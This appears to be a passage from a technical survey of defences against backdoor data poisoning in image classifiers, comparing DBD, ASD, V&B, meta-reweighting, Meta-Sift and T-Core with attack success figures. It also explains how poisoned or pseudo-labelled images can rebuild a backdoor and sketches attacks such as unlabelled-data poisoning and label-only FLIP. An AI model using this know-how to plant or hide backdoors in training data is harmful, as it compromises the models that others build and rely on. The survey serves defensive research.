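A truck image with the checkerboard and the label "cat" might have a loss of 0.02, which places it under the low-loss curve with a w of 0.99. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.98, the refined label gives it 0.9998, and sharpening moves that value even closer to 1. As with small-loss selection, the poisoned share rises if difficult clean images lose their labels while poisoned images keep theirs.

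Label refinement could not correct the truck's label even if the network predicted the right class. Every image in the labelled set has a w of at least 0.5, so its recorded label keeps at least half the weight, and refinement can soften that label but not replace it. As in co-teaching, a second network does not help if it has learned the same trigger.

The confidence penalty keeps the losses from bunching at zero, but images that the network learns early still have among the lowest losses. For a single image and ten classes, the penalised loss is smallest when the network gives the recorded label a probability of about 0.48, so the cross-entropy of every image it has learned tends to stay near 0.74.

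The prediction reverses if the network learns the backdoor slowly. The poisoned images would then have high losses at the first split and lose their labels, much as iterative trimming removed them in Shen and Sanghavi's experiments with 250 poisoned images.

An experiment in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* comes close to testing this. The researchers trained a network normally on poisoned CIFAR-10 data, kept the labels of the half of the images with the lowest losses, removed the other labels and continued with MixMatch. ASR was 100% for BadNets, 99.9% for the blended attack and 98.4% for WaNet. The procedure differed from DivideMix in using one network and a fixed split instead of a fitted mixture, but it shows that MixMatch does not stop a backdoor when a network that has already learned the trigger makes the split.

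### Ranking by loss with features learned without labels

That experiment was a control for the paper's own method, decoupling-based defence (DBD), which changes how the network learns features. DBD first trains most of the network with SimCLR, the label-free method that Liu also used. Because no labels connect the trigger to a class, poisoned images end up with features close to those of their true class.

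DBD then freezes this part and trains only the last layers on all the recorded labels. A triggered truck labelled "cat" now sits among thousands of trucks labelled "truck", so its loss is high, as with an ordinary label error. The small-loss rule works again because the network has little chance to connect the trigger to the label.

DBD ranks images by symmetric cross-entropy, the noisy-label loss that DPoE also uses. The second term of this loss grows with 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the recorded label, and has only a weak effect on training when p is near zero. In a test with 20% BadNets poisoning, using symmetric cross-entropy widened the gap in loss between poisoned and clean images. DBD keeps the labels of the 50% of images with the lowest losses, removes the other labels and trains the whole network with MixMatch.

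The experiments below used CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning. Each cell gives ASR and then clean accuracy.

| Version | BadNets | Blend | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% / 94.9% | 98.3% / 94.1% | 98.6% / 94.3% |
| DBD with ordinary features | 100% / 93.7% | 99.9% / 93.5% | 98.4% / 81.9% |
| Label-free features, cross-entropy | 5.2% / 82.3% | 12.2% / 81.9% | 9.5% / 80.3% |
| Label-free features, symmetric cross-entropy | 5.1% / 82.3% | 6.2% / 82.3% | 7.1% / 81.2% |
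| Full DBD | 1.0% / 92.4% | 1.7% / 92.2% | 0.4% / 91.2% |

The label-free features provided most of the protection. The noisy-label loss halved ASR against the blended attack but barely changed it against BadNets. Some of the remaining ASR in those rows is probably ordinary error, since a classifier that mislabels 18% of images will put about 2% of all images in any given wrong class. MixMatch then raised clean accuracy by about ten percentage points and reduced ASR further.

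The researchers also tried an attack tailored to DBD. They optimised a trigger covering the whole image so that poisoned images would cluster together in a network trained without labels. The attack had an ASR of 99.7% against ordinary training and 1.0% against DBD, probably because the trigger did not carry over to a newly trained network.

DBD is slow because its label-free stage alone takes 1,000 epochs. Gao and colleagues timed the whole procedure at almost 13 hours on CIFAR-10. In their tests, DBD also failed to stop the IAB attack. The ASR was 100%, and the rate of poisoned images in the supposedly clean set reached 9.2%. They attribute this failure to the second stage, where training the last layer on every label for ten epochs can be enough to install a backdoor.

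### Two splits that ask for opposite things

Gao and colleagues' own method, the adaptively splitting defence (ASD), replaces the long label-free stage with ten clean images per class. It trains with MixMatch from the beginning and makes a new split every epoch. On CIFAR-10, training has three stages:

1. For 60 epochs, the labelled set consists of the clean seed images and a slowly growing number of low-loss images from each class. The quota rises by ten images per class every five epochs. All other images are unlabelled.
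2. For the next 30 epochs, the half of the whole dataset with the lowest losses keeps its labels. There is no longer a quota for each class, which makes it easier to leave out poisoned images that carry the target label.
3. For the last 30 epochs, ASD makes the split by how much the loss falls in a temporary copy of the network.

The first two stages rank images by symmetric cross-entropy, as DBD does. They start from a network trained on hardly any poisoned labels, so low loss is again a reasonable sign of a correct label. When Gao and colleagues enlarged the labelled set faster, many poisoned images entered it and the defence failed, especially against WaNet. The defence also failed when they left out the first stage, which made the initial split close to random.

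After two stages, the labelled set still lacks difficult clean images, because their losses are as high as those of poisoned ones. For the third stage, ASD therefore copies the current network and trains the copy for one epoch on the full dataset with all its recorded labels, updating only some of the layers. It compares each image's loss before and after, keeps the labels of the half whose loss fell least, and discards the copy. Invented losses for four images show why this helps:

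| Image | Recorded label | Loss before | Loss in the copy | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical truck | "truck" | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Truck from an odd angle | "truck" | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Truck with the trigger | "cat" | 3.0 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| Truck, ordinary label error | "frog" | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |

Ranking by loss cannot distinguish the second truck from the third, but the copy learns the trigger within an epoch, which reveals the third. This method applies the reversed rule behind Anti-Backdoor Learning to a copy so that the real network does not have to learn the backdoor.

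The table also shows two limits. A network that already has the backdoor starts with a low loss on the triggered truck, so the loss has no room to fall and the image keeps its label. The ordinary label error would probably keep its label too, because a network cannot learn an isolated mistake in one epoch. ASD's last split is designed for poison, so it may let back in the random errors that its earlier splits removed.

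In the original 2023 experiments with 5% poisoning on CIFAR-10, ASD kept the attack success rate (ASR) of BadNets, Blend, WaNet and IAB between 1.2% and 1.7%, with clean accuracy above 93%. In a test at a higher poisoning rate, accuracy was only about 80% without the third stage. Training took just under three hours. Adding ASD's last split to DBD shortened DBD's final stage from 190 epochs to 25, with accuracy above 91% and ASR below 4%.

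The seed images do not all have to be clean. With up to three poisoned images among the 100 seeds, ASR stayed at or below 4.1%. With four, it was 1.3% for BadNets and 5.4% for WaNet, but 99.9% for the blended attack. Gao and colleagues also replaced the seeds with 100 images from ImageNet, a different dataset, and first trained the network briefly on these. ASR against the three attacks was then between 2.4% and 3.5%, so a defender may not need any trusted images from the suspect dataset.

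### A network trained to learn the backdoor

*The Victim and The Beneficiary* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also uses two networks, but gives them opposite tasks. The Victim learns the backdoor as thoroughly as possible and serves as a detector. The Beneficiary is the network the defender will use.

The method (V&B) splits the data by the entropy of the Victim's current predictions, whereas Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection sums the entropy over epochs. After one epoch on the full dataset, V&B rescales the entropies to between 0 and 1 and treats images below a fixed threshold as suspicious. From then on, the Victim trains only on suspicious images. This makes its predictions on images with the trigger even more confident and delays its learning of the ordinary classes, so the split should improve as training goes on.

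The Beneficiary first trains on the images that are not suspicious. To weaken the effect of any poisoned images among them, V&B finds the region of an image to which the network responds most strongly, which in a poisoned image is often the trigger, and blends it with the same region of another image.

The last stage adds the suspicious images back without their labels, and the Beneficiary predicts new ones. Zhu and colleagues point out that if the Beneficiary still has a backdoor, it will assign poisoned images to the target class again, which strengthens the backdoor. They therefore subtract the Victim's predicted probabilities from the predicted label and set negative values to zero.

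Suppose the Beneficiary predicts "cat" for a triggered truck and the Victim gives "cat" a probability of 0.98. The label's weight falls from 1 to 0.02, so the image has almost no influence on training. If the Beneficiary correctly predicts "truck" and the Victim gives "truck" a probability of only 0.01, the label keeps a weight of 0.99. V&B also applies the subtraction to the labelled set, where it can suppress poisoned images that the split missed. If the Victim learns the trigger poorly, neither the split nor the subtraction stops the attack.

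### How the splitting defences compare

In the most recent comparison, from 2026, Zhao and Wressnegger tested these methods alongside Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection and Harvey, their own earlier defence. Harvey trains a reference network to learn the backdoor and repeatedly uses that network to split the data again. The table shows ASR for dirty-label attacks on CIFAR-10 at 5% poisoning. The figures for each attack are averages over five runs, and the last two rows average over the seven attacks.

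| Attack | DBD | V&B | Harvey | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2.2% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Blend | 7.3% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.5% |
| IAB | 99.8% | 13.9% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| WaNet | 2.4% | 1.1% | 1.8% | 17.3% |
| ISSBA | 10.9% | 0.6% | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| Low Frequency | 96.7% | 57.3% | 39.6% | 5.7% |
| Adaptive Blend | 6.1% | 96.0% | 75.4% | 34.8% |
| Average ASR | 32.2% | 24.4% | 17.4% | 9.9% |
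| Average clean accuracy | 92.5% | 93.9% | 93.6% | 93.2% |

Every method handled the simple patch, but each had at least one serious weakness. V&B and Harvey, which rely on a network that learns the backdoor, did worst against Adaptive Blend. Its poisoned training images contain only pieces of the trigger, which probably makes it harder for such a network to make high-confidence predictions on them early in training. DBD, which learns features without labels, did well against the same attack.

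ASD had the lowest average of the four, but it was the only one with clean seed images. Its result for WaNet was ten times the figure in the original paper and varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 21.2 percentage points. V&B's results for the low-frequency attack varied even more, with a standard deviation of 41.8 points.

Results on other datasets were less favourable. On GTSRB, V&B stopped BadNets, but ASR was 46.0% for WaNet and above 78% for the other five dirty-label attacks. On Tiny-ImageNet, ASR was at least 96% in every case with DBD, but with V&B it was 2.4% or less for BadNets, Blend, IAB and WaNet.

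Zhao and Wressnegger ran each rival defence with its default settings, though a defender who knew the attack might find better ones. They also had an interest in the outcome because they were proposing a defence of their own, which averaged an ASR of 2.0% on the same seven attacks. But Gao and colleagues had already found some of the same failures in DBD, measuring an ASR of 100% for IAB on CIFAR-10 and 99.9% for Blend on GTSRB, close to the 2026 figures. The two groups disagreed about IAB on GTSRB, where Gao and colleagues reported 100% and Zhao and Wressnegger reported 0.3%.

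The comparison also casts doubt on the value of the semi-supervised step. Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection omits it, yet its average clean accuracy of 94.4% was higher than that of all four methods in the table. Recovering the suspicious images would matter more with a small or varied dataset, but V&B and DBD showed no such benefit on unpoisoned Tiny-ImageNet, where they reached 58.9% and 51.8% accuracy, compared with 62.2% for ordinary training. DBD also took about 12 times as long as ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 39 times as long on GTSRB.

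### Correcting the labels

A defender can also relabel suspect images and then train in the ordinary way. Besides removing poison, this can teach the network to ignore the trigger, for example when an image of a truck containing the trigger is relabelled "truck".

Suppose a detector finds 2,000 of 2,500 poisoned images. If the defender deletes them, all 500 remaining images with the checkerboard are labelled "cat". If the defender instead gives the 2,000 images their true labels, only 20% of the images with the checkerboard are labelled "cat". A network that fits these proportions will usually give a triggered truck its true class.

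The benefit of relabelling depends on how many poisoned images the defender finds. In the Anti-Backdoor Learning experiments, relabelling the isolated 1% of images failed. Even if every new label had been right, 90% of the triggered images would have kept the target label.

Whether relabelling works also depends on where the new labels come from, since a backdoored network will predict the attacker's label again. *Training Set Cleansing of Backdoor Poisoning by Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) therefore uses features learned without labels, as DBD does, and combines filtering with relabelling. *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game* (2023) introduces a "non-adversarial backdoor", in which the defender adds their own mark to a small number of suspect images and gives these images pseudo-labels. After training, this mark cancels the effect of the attacker's trigger, so the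 defender adds the mark to inputs when using the network.

*Mellivora Capensis* is a defence that looks for images whose predictions change unusually little under perturbation. Relabelling raised its average clean accuracy from 84.29% to 86.65% and reduced ASR from 0.33% to 0.03%. Almost all the protection was in place before relabelling, which mainly improved accuracy.

### When guessed labels rebuild the backdoor

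Removing the label "cat" from a poisoned image of a truck leaves the checkerboard trigger in the image. If the network still associates the checkerboard with cats, it will give the image the pseudo-label "cat", and training on that label will restore the association that the split was meant to break.

Sharpening can amplify the error. Suppose the network gives a truck image containing the trigger a probability of 0.6 for "cat", the target class, and 0.4 for "truck". Sharpening raises the 0.6 to 0.69. If the network learns to match this, the next round raises it to 0.84. If "cat" starts at 0.4 instead, the same two rounds lower it to 0.31 and then 0.16. In this simplified case, training on the unlabelled images strengthens the backdoor if the network initially gives the target class a higher probability than the true class, and erases it if the true class starts higher.

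The starting point depends largely on how many poisoned images remain in the labelled set. If the split misses 100 of 2,500 poisoned images, those 100 may be enough to teach the network the trigger, and the other 2,400 then reinforce it through their pseudo-labels. Such a tipping point would help explain why ASD's ASR against the blended attack was 0.8% with three poisoned seeds and 99.9% with four. It would also fit the large differences between runs of the same defence in the 2026 comparison, although neither paper tested this explanation.

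Attackers can also target semi-supervised learning directly. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* mentions a 2021 attack by Yan and colleagues, but sets it aside because it requires control over parts of the training process such as the loss. Carlini's *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) describes an attack that only requires adding data. The attacker chooses an image for the model to misclassify, then adds a series of unlabelled images that change gradually from a correctly labelled example of the target class into the chosen image. Neighbouring images in the series look alike, so the network's guesses spread the target label along the series to the chosen image. Poisoning 0.1% of the dataset can be enough. However, the attack targets one particular image and does not create a trigger that works on other images.

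An attacker does not directly decide which images lose their labels under DBD, ASD or V&B. But DBD, and ASD in its first two stages, are likely to put an image with a conspicuously wrong label in the unlabelled set, so an attacker who knows the defence could place such a series there on purpose. The tailored attack on DBD did not try this, because it was designed to make poisoned images cluster together. Gao and colleagues likewise optimised a trigger to evade ASD's last split, and the attack's ASR fell from 99.8% without a defence to 1.4% with ASD.

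Clean-label attacks pose a different problem for pseudo-labels. If the target class is "cat" and a triggered image really shows a cat, even a network with no backdoor will predict "cat", which restores the attacker's pairing of trigger and target class.

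## Reweighting examples with a small trusted set

A low loss can mean that an image is correctly labelled or that the model has learned a trigger, so a defender who ranks images by loss has to know in advance which end of the ranking to discard. In *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) describe a similar conflict between methods for noisy labels, which favour examples with a low loss, and methods for rare classes, which favour examples with a high loss. They argue that the developer needs a small trusted set to determine which examples are useful. Their algorithm gives a training example more weight if learning from it also lowers the loss on the trusted set, an approach known as meta-reweighting.

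### Looking one step ahead

The ideal weights would be those that give the lowest trusted loss at the end of training. Finding them exactly would mean training a new network for every choice of weights, so the algorithm chooses new weights for each batch by looking one gradient step ahead:

1. Give each example i in the batch a provisional weight εᵢ and write down the parameters that a trial step would produce, θ̂ = θ − α Σ εᵢgᵢ. Here θ stands for the current parameters, gᵢ for the gradient of the example's loss, and α for the step size.
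2. Compute how the average loss on the trusted set at θ̂ would change if εᵢ rose slightly from zero.
3. Give the example a positive weight if the trusted loss would fall, and zero weight otherwise. Rescale the weights to sum to one.
4. Return to θ and take the real training step with these weights.

The second step has a simple answer. Raising εᵢ moves the parameters in the direction −αgᵢ. If v is the gradient of the average trusted loss, the trusted loss changes at the rate −α(v·gᵢ), where the dot product v·gᵢ multiplies matching entries of the two gradients and adds up the results. The weight is therefore

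wᵢ = max(0, v·gᵢ) / Σₖ max(0, v·gₖ).

The product v·gᵢ measures the agreement between a training example and the trusted set. It is positive when a small step that lowers the loss on the example also lowers the trusted loss. If no example in the batch has positive agreement, all the weights are zero.

In a fully connected layer, the agreement between a training example and a trusted one is the product of two similarities, one between the layer's inputs for the two examples and one between the gradients at the layer's output. A truck labelled "frog" produces inputs similar to those of a trusted truck but an opposing gradient, so the product is negative.

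Ren and colleagues prove that the loss on the trusted set never rises during training if the step size is small enough and each step uses the whole set. The algorithm takes about three times as long as ordinary training. They tested it twice on CIFAR-10 with 40% label noise. The first test spread the errors over all classes and used 1,000 trusted images and a larger network. The second put all the errors in a single class and used only ten trusted images per class.

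| Training method | Errors spread over all classes | Errors in one class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.0% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary training, then fine-tuning on trusted images | 78.7% | 82.8% |
| Random weights | 86.1% | 69.5% |
| Learning to Reweight | 86.9% | 86.7% |

When the errors were spread out, random weights did almost as well as the algorithm, so this test provides little evidence about the value of the trusted set. The trusted set made a much larger difference when all the errors were in one class. This case is more relevant because a dirty-label attack with one target class produces the same kind of label noise, plus a trigger. In further tests with errors in one class, reducing the trusted set to 15 images in total lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points, and using more than 100 brought no further gain.

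### A learned weighting rule

Learning to Reweight computes new weights for each batch. *Meta-Weight-Net* (2019) instead trains a small network that takes an example's loss as input and returns its weight. The classifier takes a trial step on the weighted batch, the algorithm adjusts the small network to lower the loss on the trusted set after that step, and the classifier then takes its real step. *CMW-Net* (2022) notes that the learned rule can reproduce many hand-designed weighting schemes. If the weight falls as the loss rises, the rule is a soft version of small-loss selection, whereas a weight that rises with the loss favours high-loss examples.

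The defender therefore no longer has to choose between discarding high-loss and low-loss examples. But Meta-Weight-Net always gives two examples with the same loss the same weight, so it cannot keep a difficult clean image of a truck and drop a triggered one with an equally high loss. Learning to Reweight can do this if the two images' gradients differ.

### One content feature and one trigger feature

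A model with two parameters, a and b, illustrates what the agreement measures on poisoned data. Each input has the form (c, t), where c is 1 for a truck and −1 for a cat, and t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The label + means "truck" and − means "cat", the target class. The model computes the score s = ac + bt and gives + a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

The label + is coded as y = 1 and the label − as y = −1. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then −yq(c, t), where q is the probability the model gives the label opposite the recorded one. At the start, a and b are zero, so q is ½ for every example. The trusted set contains one truck and one cat, both without the trigger, and their average gradient is v = (−½, 0).

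| Example | Input | Label | Gradient | Agreement with v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean truck | (1, 0) | + | (−½, 0) | ¼ |
| Clean cat | (−1, 0) | − | (−½, 0) | ¼ |
| Dirty-label poison | (1, 1) | − | (½, ½) | −¼ |
| Clean-label poison | (−1, 1) | − | (−½, ½) | ¼ |

The dirty-label poison gets zero weight because its label contradicts its content. The clean-label poison gets the same weight as a clean image, although a step on it lowers b and so teaches the model to associate the trigger with "cat". This happens because no trusted image contains the trigger, so the second entry of v is zero and a training example's effect on b doesn't count towards the agreement.

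A defender who knew the trigger could add a triggered truck with its correct label to the trusted set. The dirty-label poison's agreement would then fall to −⅓, but the clean-label poison's agreement would still be positive, at ⅙.

The signal becomes much weaker once the model fits the poison. Suppose ordinary training has produced a = 2 and b = −6. The model then gives a triggered truck a 98.2% probability of being a cat, so q is only 0.018 for the dirty-label poison. It also classifies the trusted images well, with a q of 0.119. The poison's agreement is −0.018 × 0.119, or about −0.002, which is less than a hundredth of its original size. A clean truck's agreement is 0.014.

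The poison's agreement is still negative, so in this exact calculation it still gets zero weight. In real training, the agreement also varies with the choice of batch and the images' other content. A random disturbance of 0.005 would hardly matter at the start, but here it would raise the poison's agreement to 0.003 and give it about a fifth of a clean truck's weight. Excluding the poison at this stage would not remove the backdoor either, because clean images have t = 0, so training on them never changes b.

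### What a trusted set without triggers can detect

A backdoored model can do well on clean images, so a trusted set without triggers can reveal a backdoor only through side effects on ordinary images. A dirty-label attack has such effects early in training. While the network still treats a triggered truck much like any other truck, training on one labelled "cat" makes it more likely to classify ordinary trucks as cats, which raises the loss on trusted trucks. Once the network learns to distinguish triggered trucks by the trigger, this effect largely disappears.

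The agreement may even change sign in a deep network. The two-feature model has separate parameters for content and trigger, but the later layers of a backdoored network may represent a triggered truck much like a cat. The truck would then resemble the trusted cats and share their label, so the layer-by-layer formula would give it a small positive agreement. Like small-loss selection, meta-reweighting therefore has to exclude the poison before the network learns the trigger. It should work best if it sets the weights from the first step, without a warm-up on the full dataset.

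Ren and colleagues did not test this prediction, as their experiments covered wrong labels and rare classes. The closest evidence on backdoored data comes from Meta-Sift, described below, which uses learned weights to select clean images rather than to train the final classifier.

### Three phases of meta-reweighting

Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, analysed how the weights develop under label noise. In their version, each weight lies between 0 and 1 and carries over from one step to the next. It changes in proportion to

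uᵢ Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ)uⱼ,

where the sum runs over the trusted examples, u is the prediction minus the recorded label, and K measures how similarly the network treats two inputs. More exactly, K is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output on the two inputs. The expression is another form of the agreement v·gᵢ, up to a constant factor.

Their main theorem divides training into three phases:

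- Alignment: the weights of correctly labelled examples rise to 1 and those of mislabelled ones fall to 0.
- Filtering: the mislabelled examples stay at 0 while the network fits the trusted set.
- Post-filtering: the errors on the trusted set have become so small that approximation errors can outweigh the signal, and mislabelled examples may regain weight.

In an experiment with two classes of handwritten digits, the weights went through all three phases. Late in training, the weights of the mislabelled digits drifted slightly away from zero, so slowly that the damage would take many epochs to build up.

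The theorem assumes two classes, a squared-error loss, small steps and a very wide network whose output starts at zero. It also requires K to be clearly positive for any two inputs of the same class and clearly negative for any two of different classes, although the theorem still holds if a constant is added to all the values. A backdoor conflicts with these conditions in several ways.

A shared trigger makes images of different classes more alike. In the two-feature model, K is the dot product of the inputs. For a triggered truck (1, 1) and a triggered cat (−1, 1), K is 0 when it should be negative, and doubling the trigger's strength raises it to 3. This need not disrupt the alignment phase, because the weights depend only on similarity to trusted images, and the triggered truck still has the correct K of 1 with the trusted truck and −1 with the trusted cat.

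The assumption about width is more serious because K hardly changes during training in a very wide network, whereas a practical network learns new features, and the trigger can become one of them. The theorem also assumes that the network's output starts at zero, which rules out a warm-up on poisoned data. Every correctly labelled example counts as clean under the theorem, including clean-label poison, so such poison is guaranteed a weight of 1 where the theorem's conditions hold.

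The third phase is also more dangerous with a backdoor than with random errors. A few mislabelled images that regain some weight do little harm, but 100 poisoned images among 50,000 can be enough to implant a backdoor. A defender could reduce this risk by freezing the weights when the trusted loss stops falling, but that loss is measured on ordinary images, so the defender cannot tell from it whether the network has learned the trigger.

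Zhang and colleagues also propose a method that needs less computation because it avoids differentiating through a trial step. It compares images by their features in the network's second-to-last layer and raises the weight of an image whose label matches the trusted images it most resembles. With 2,000 trusted images and 40% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-100, it reached 73.2% accuracy, compared with 42.7% for ordinary training and 47.7% for co-teaching, which uses no trusted images. Meta-Weight-Net markedly overfitted the wrong labels in their comparison. Their main experiments cover only label noise. On backdoored data, the feature-based method would depend on features that the trigger can alter.

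### How much poison a trusted set can contain

Reweighting assumes that the trusted set is clean. A developer whose data all come from the web has no separate source of clean images, so they must pick them out of the suspect dataset and may include poisoned ones by mistake. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) measured how such mistakes affect five methods that need a trusted set, among them the frequency detector, MNTD, Neural Cleanse and I-BAU. The frequency detector looks for poisoned images, and MNTD predicts whether a trained network has a backdoor. Neural Cleanse and I-BAU reconstruct possible triggers and retrain the network to ignore them.

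| Method | Measure | Clean trusted set | Contaminated trusted set | Bad images in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Poisoned images found | 99.95% | 3.11% | 1 of 100 |
| MNTD | Detection score (50% is chance) | 99.92% | 62.78% | 10 of 1,000 |
| I-BAU | ASR | 12.58% | 81.82% | 8 of 1,000 |
| Neural Cleanse | ASR | 18.83% | 62.67% | 30 of 1,000 |
| Meta-Weight-Net | Clean accuracy | 91.18% | 81.84% | 20 of 100 |

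Meta-Weight-Net looks by far the most tolerant of errors in its trusted set. Even with 20 wrong labels among its 100 trusted images, its accuracy stayed well above the 69.99% of ordinary training. But the training data and trusted set in that test both contained random label errors, not poisoned images that all support the same rule. The adaptively splitting defence failed against the blended attack with only four poisoned images among its 100 seed images.

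The two-feature model suggests why a small amount of poison in the trusted set can be enough. Suppose a share r of the trusted set consists of triggered trucks labelled "cat". At the start of training, the dirty-label poison in the training data gets a positive weight only if r exceeds one third. This threshold falls as the model learns to recognise trucks and cats, because its loss on the clean trusted images shrinks while the poisoned ones keep a high loss and contribute a growing share of the trusted gradient. The threshold is 6.3% with a = 2 and b = 0, and 0.9% with a = 4.

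Checking images by hand does not reliably produce a clean enough set. Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 people from three data-labelling companies and gave each 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 100 of them poisoned. Across ten dirty-label attacks, the inspectors missed 10.8% of the poisoned images on average. They also rejected about 9% of the clean images across all the attacks. At these rates, a set that passed inspection would still be about 1.3% poisoned, more than the 0.8% that defeated I-BAU. When the attack left the labels correct, the inspectors missed over 86% of the poisoned images, which is hardly better than guessing.

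Automatic selection did no better. One tested method follows the rule behind Anti-Backdoor Learning and keeps the images with the highest losses early in training. Against a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, its selection contained about as much poison as a random one. When 20% of the labels were randomly wrong, about 90% of the supposedly clean images it selected were mislabelled, 4.5 times as many as in a random selection.

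### How Meta-Sift finds clean images

Meta-Sift looks for a small clean subset without needing a trusted set. Zeng and colleagues reason that a model trained only on clean data should have a high loss on poisoned data. They therefore look for a way to split the dataset so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. Testing every split is impossible, so each image gets a weight between 0 and 1 for how much it belongs to the training part. As in Meta-Weight-Net, a small network with 100 nodes computes this weight from the image's loss.

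The algorithm trains a classifier and a weighting network together, a pair that Zeng and colleagues call a Sifter:

1. The classifier trains for one epoch on the whole dataset with equal weights.
2. In a second epoch, the classifier takes a trial step on each weighted batch.
3. The algorithm adjusts the weighting network to raise the loss on the left-out part, in which each image counts by one minus its weight. To save computation, it uses gradients from only some of the last layers.
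4. The classifier takes its real step with the new weights.

The algorithm trains five Sifters from different random starting points. It then randomly crops, rotates, flips and blurs every image, gives each Sifter a different version, and averages the weights the Sifters assign to that image. The images with the highest average weight in each class form the trusted set.

On CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift selected 1,000 images with no bad ones in all 12 attack settings, which included label errors, clean-label attacks and dirty-label backdoors. The whole procedure took about 500 seconds. Three of the five rival methods first need a fully trained network, and that training alone took 5,411 seconds. However, Meta-Sift needs a lot of memory because it keeps several Sifters and several altered copies of the dataset.

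These results are surprising given the earlier evidence that a network can learn a strong trigger within two epochs. The random alterations probably explain much of the success. In a test with a patch trigger on 5% of the data, Meta-Sift could select up to 5,170 images without including poison when it altered the images, but only 280 when it didn't. Cropping or flipping an image can remove a patch or move it away from its usual corner, which would raise the loss of a poisoned image even if the network had learned the trigger. The number of Sifters also matters, since a single Sifter could select only 1,550 clean images.

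An attacker who knows the method can try to disguise the poison. Zeng and colleagues added noise to poisoned images so that a model trained on clean data would predict the attacker's labels, which reduced the average loss on the poison from 5.1 to 0.0015. All 1,000 selected images were still clean, and the patch attack still had an ASR of 88.9% against an undefended model.

Meta-Sift relies on clean images being the majority in each class. It selected only clean images when 40% of a class was poisoned. At 50%, its selection contained 24% to 63% as much poison as a random selection. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with a single target class reaches 50% by poisoning 10% of the dataset, because there are then as many images mislabelled as cats, for example, as the 5,000 real cat images.

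When the selected images served as the trusted set for I-BAU, the ASR of a patch attack on traffic signs was 10.7%, compared with 12.6% for a randomly chosen clean set and 96.6% for a random sample of the poisoned data. With the selected images, Meta-Weight-Net also reached about the same accuracy on noisy labels as with a separate clean set. Doing without a trusted set can require much more computation. FaMUS, a faster form of meta-reweighting, has a version in which two networks supply labels for each other, and Zeng and colleagues found that it added seven times as much computation as the version with a trusted set.

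### Growing a trusted core

Meta-Sift's selection is too small to train a good classifier on its own. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Transfer Learning*, start with a small clean core and enlarge it until it covers most of the dataset. (This is Yechao Zhang, not Yiming Zhang, who led the work on the three phases.) They study transfer learning, in which a developer takes an encoder that someone else has trained to turn images into features and adds a few layers for a new task. The encoder, the dataset or both may contain a backdoor, and the developer has the resources to train only a small part of the network.

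Meta-Sift often failed in this setting, even against simple patch and blended attacks. When only the last layers train, clean and poisoned images are harder to tell apart by their features or losses. The defence, Trusted Core Bootstrapping (T-Core), therefore begins with a different test:

1. For each class, T-Core groups the images by their internal representations at several layers and keeps those that belong to the largest group at every layer. Of these, it selects the images whose nearest neighbours stay the same from layer to layer, up to 1% of the class.
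2. It trains the last layers on these seeds with deliberately wrong labels and on the remaining data with the recorded labels. This spoils the classification of clean images but leaves the trigger's effect largely intact, so the images with the highest losses are probably clean. T-Core adds them to the core and repeats the step.
3. It uses the core to find the parts of the encoder that matter for ordinary classification, and resets the least useful 10% or so.
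4. It trains the last layers and the reset parts on the core and adds the images with the lowest losses, at first from each class separately and then from the whole dataset.
5. It trains a temporary copy of the model on the images still outside the core and, much as in the last split of the adaptively splitting defence, adds those whose loss falls least. It repeats this until the core contains 90% of the dataset.

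In the second step, high loss is a sign that an image is clean, because the model has been trained to misclassify clean images. By the fourth step, the model has learned from clean images, so high loss is a sign that an image may be poisoned.

The seeds contained no poison in 212 of 225 tests, which covered nine attacks on each of five datasets at five poisoning rates. On CIFAR-10 with 1,250 poisoned images, the second step could enlarge the core to 10,000 images while admitting at most seven poisoned ones. At 25,000 images, it admitted up to 387 poisoned ones, so T-Core stops this step at 20% of the data.

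The later steps also worked well with a small core. On traffic signs, with clean images equal to 10% of the original data, they reduced the ASR of the patch attack from 95.0% to 4.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 81.8% to 78.7%. Fine-tuning the backdoored classifier on the same images with FT-SAM left an ASR of 20.6% and an accuracy of only 21.9%. The full procedure kept ASR below 10% whether the backdoor was in the dataset, in the encoder, or in both with the same trigger. Finding the useful parts of the encoder requires training less than 1% of its parameters, and the later training updates less than 10% of them.

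The fifth step still assumes that a model learns poison faster than difficult clean images, an assumption Zhang and colleagues themselves call unreliable in transfer learning. With a clean encoder and a poisoned dataset, they found that the model learned patch-triggered images about as fast as clean ones, and images with a blended trigger more slowly. When they ran Anti-Backdoor Learning on traffic signs in this setting, none of the 392 images it isolated as most suspicious were poisoned in either attack. They argue that any slowly learned poison that enters the core would need many more images and more training to take effect. The earlier steps may also matter more than the last one, since by then the model has already trained on a large, mostly clean core.

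## Backdoors made only of wrong labels and backdoors with none

Most of the attacks so far give a training image both a trigger and a wrong label. FLIP changes only labels, so its poison is purely label noise, while clean-label attacks change only images and add no label noise. In the experiments, two standard ways of finding label errors did poorly against FLIP, but several selection defences stopped one clean-label attack almost completely. These results are the opposite of what we would expect if backdoor poisoning were mainly a label-noise problem.

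### A trigger that no training image contains

Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, designed FLIP for attackers who supply labels but not images, such as a group of crowd workers. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker adds the trigger to copies of images from a source class, such as trucks, and labels the copies as the target class, such as deer. The attacker trains networks on this data and records how their parameters change.
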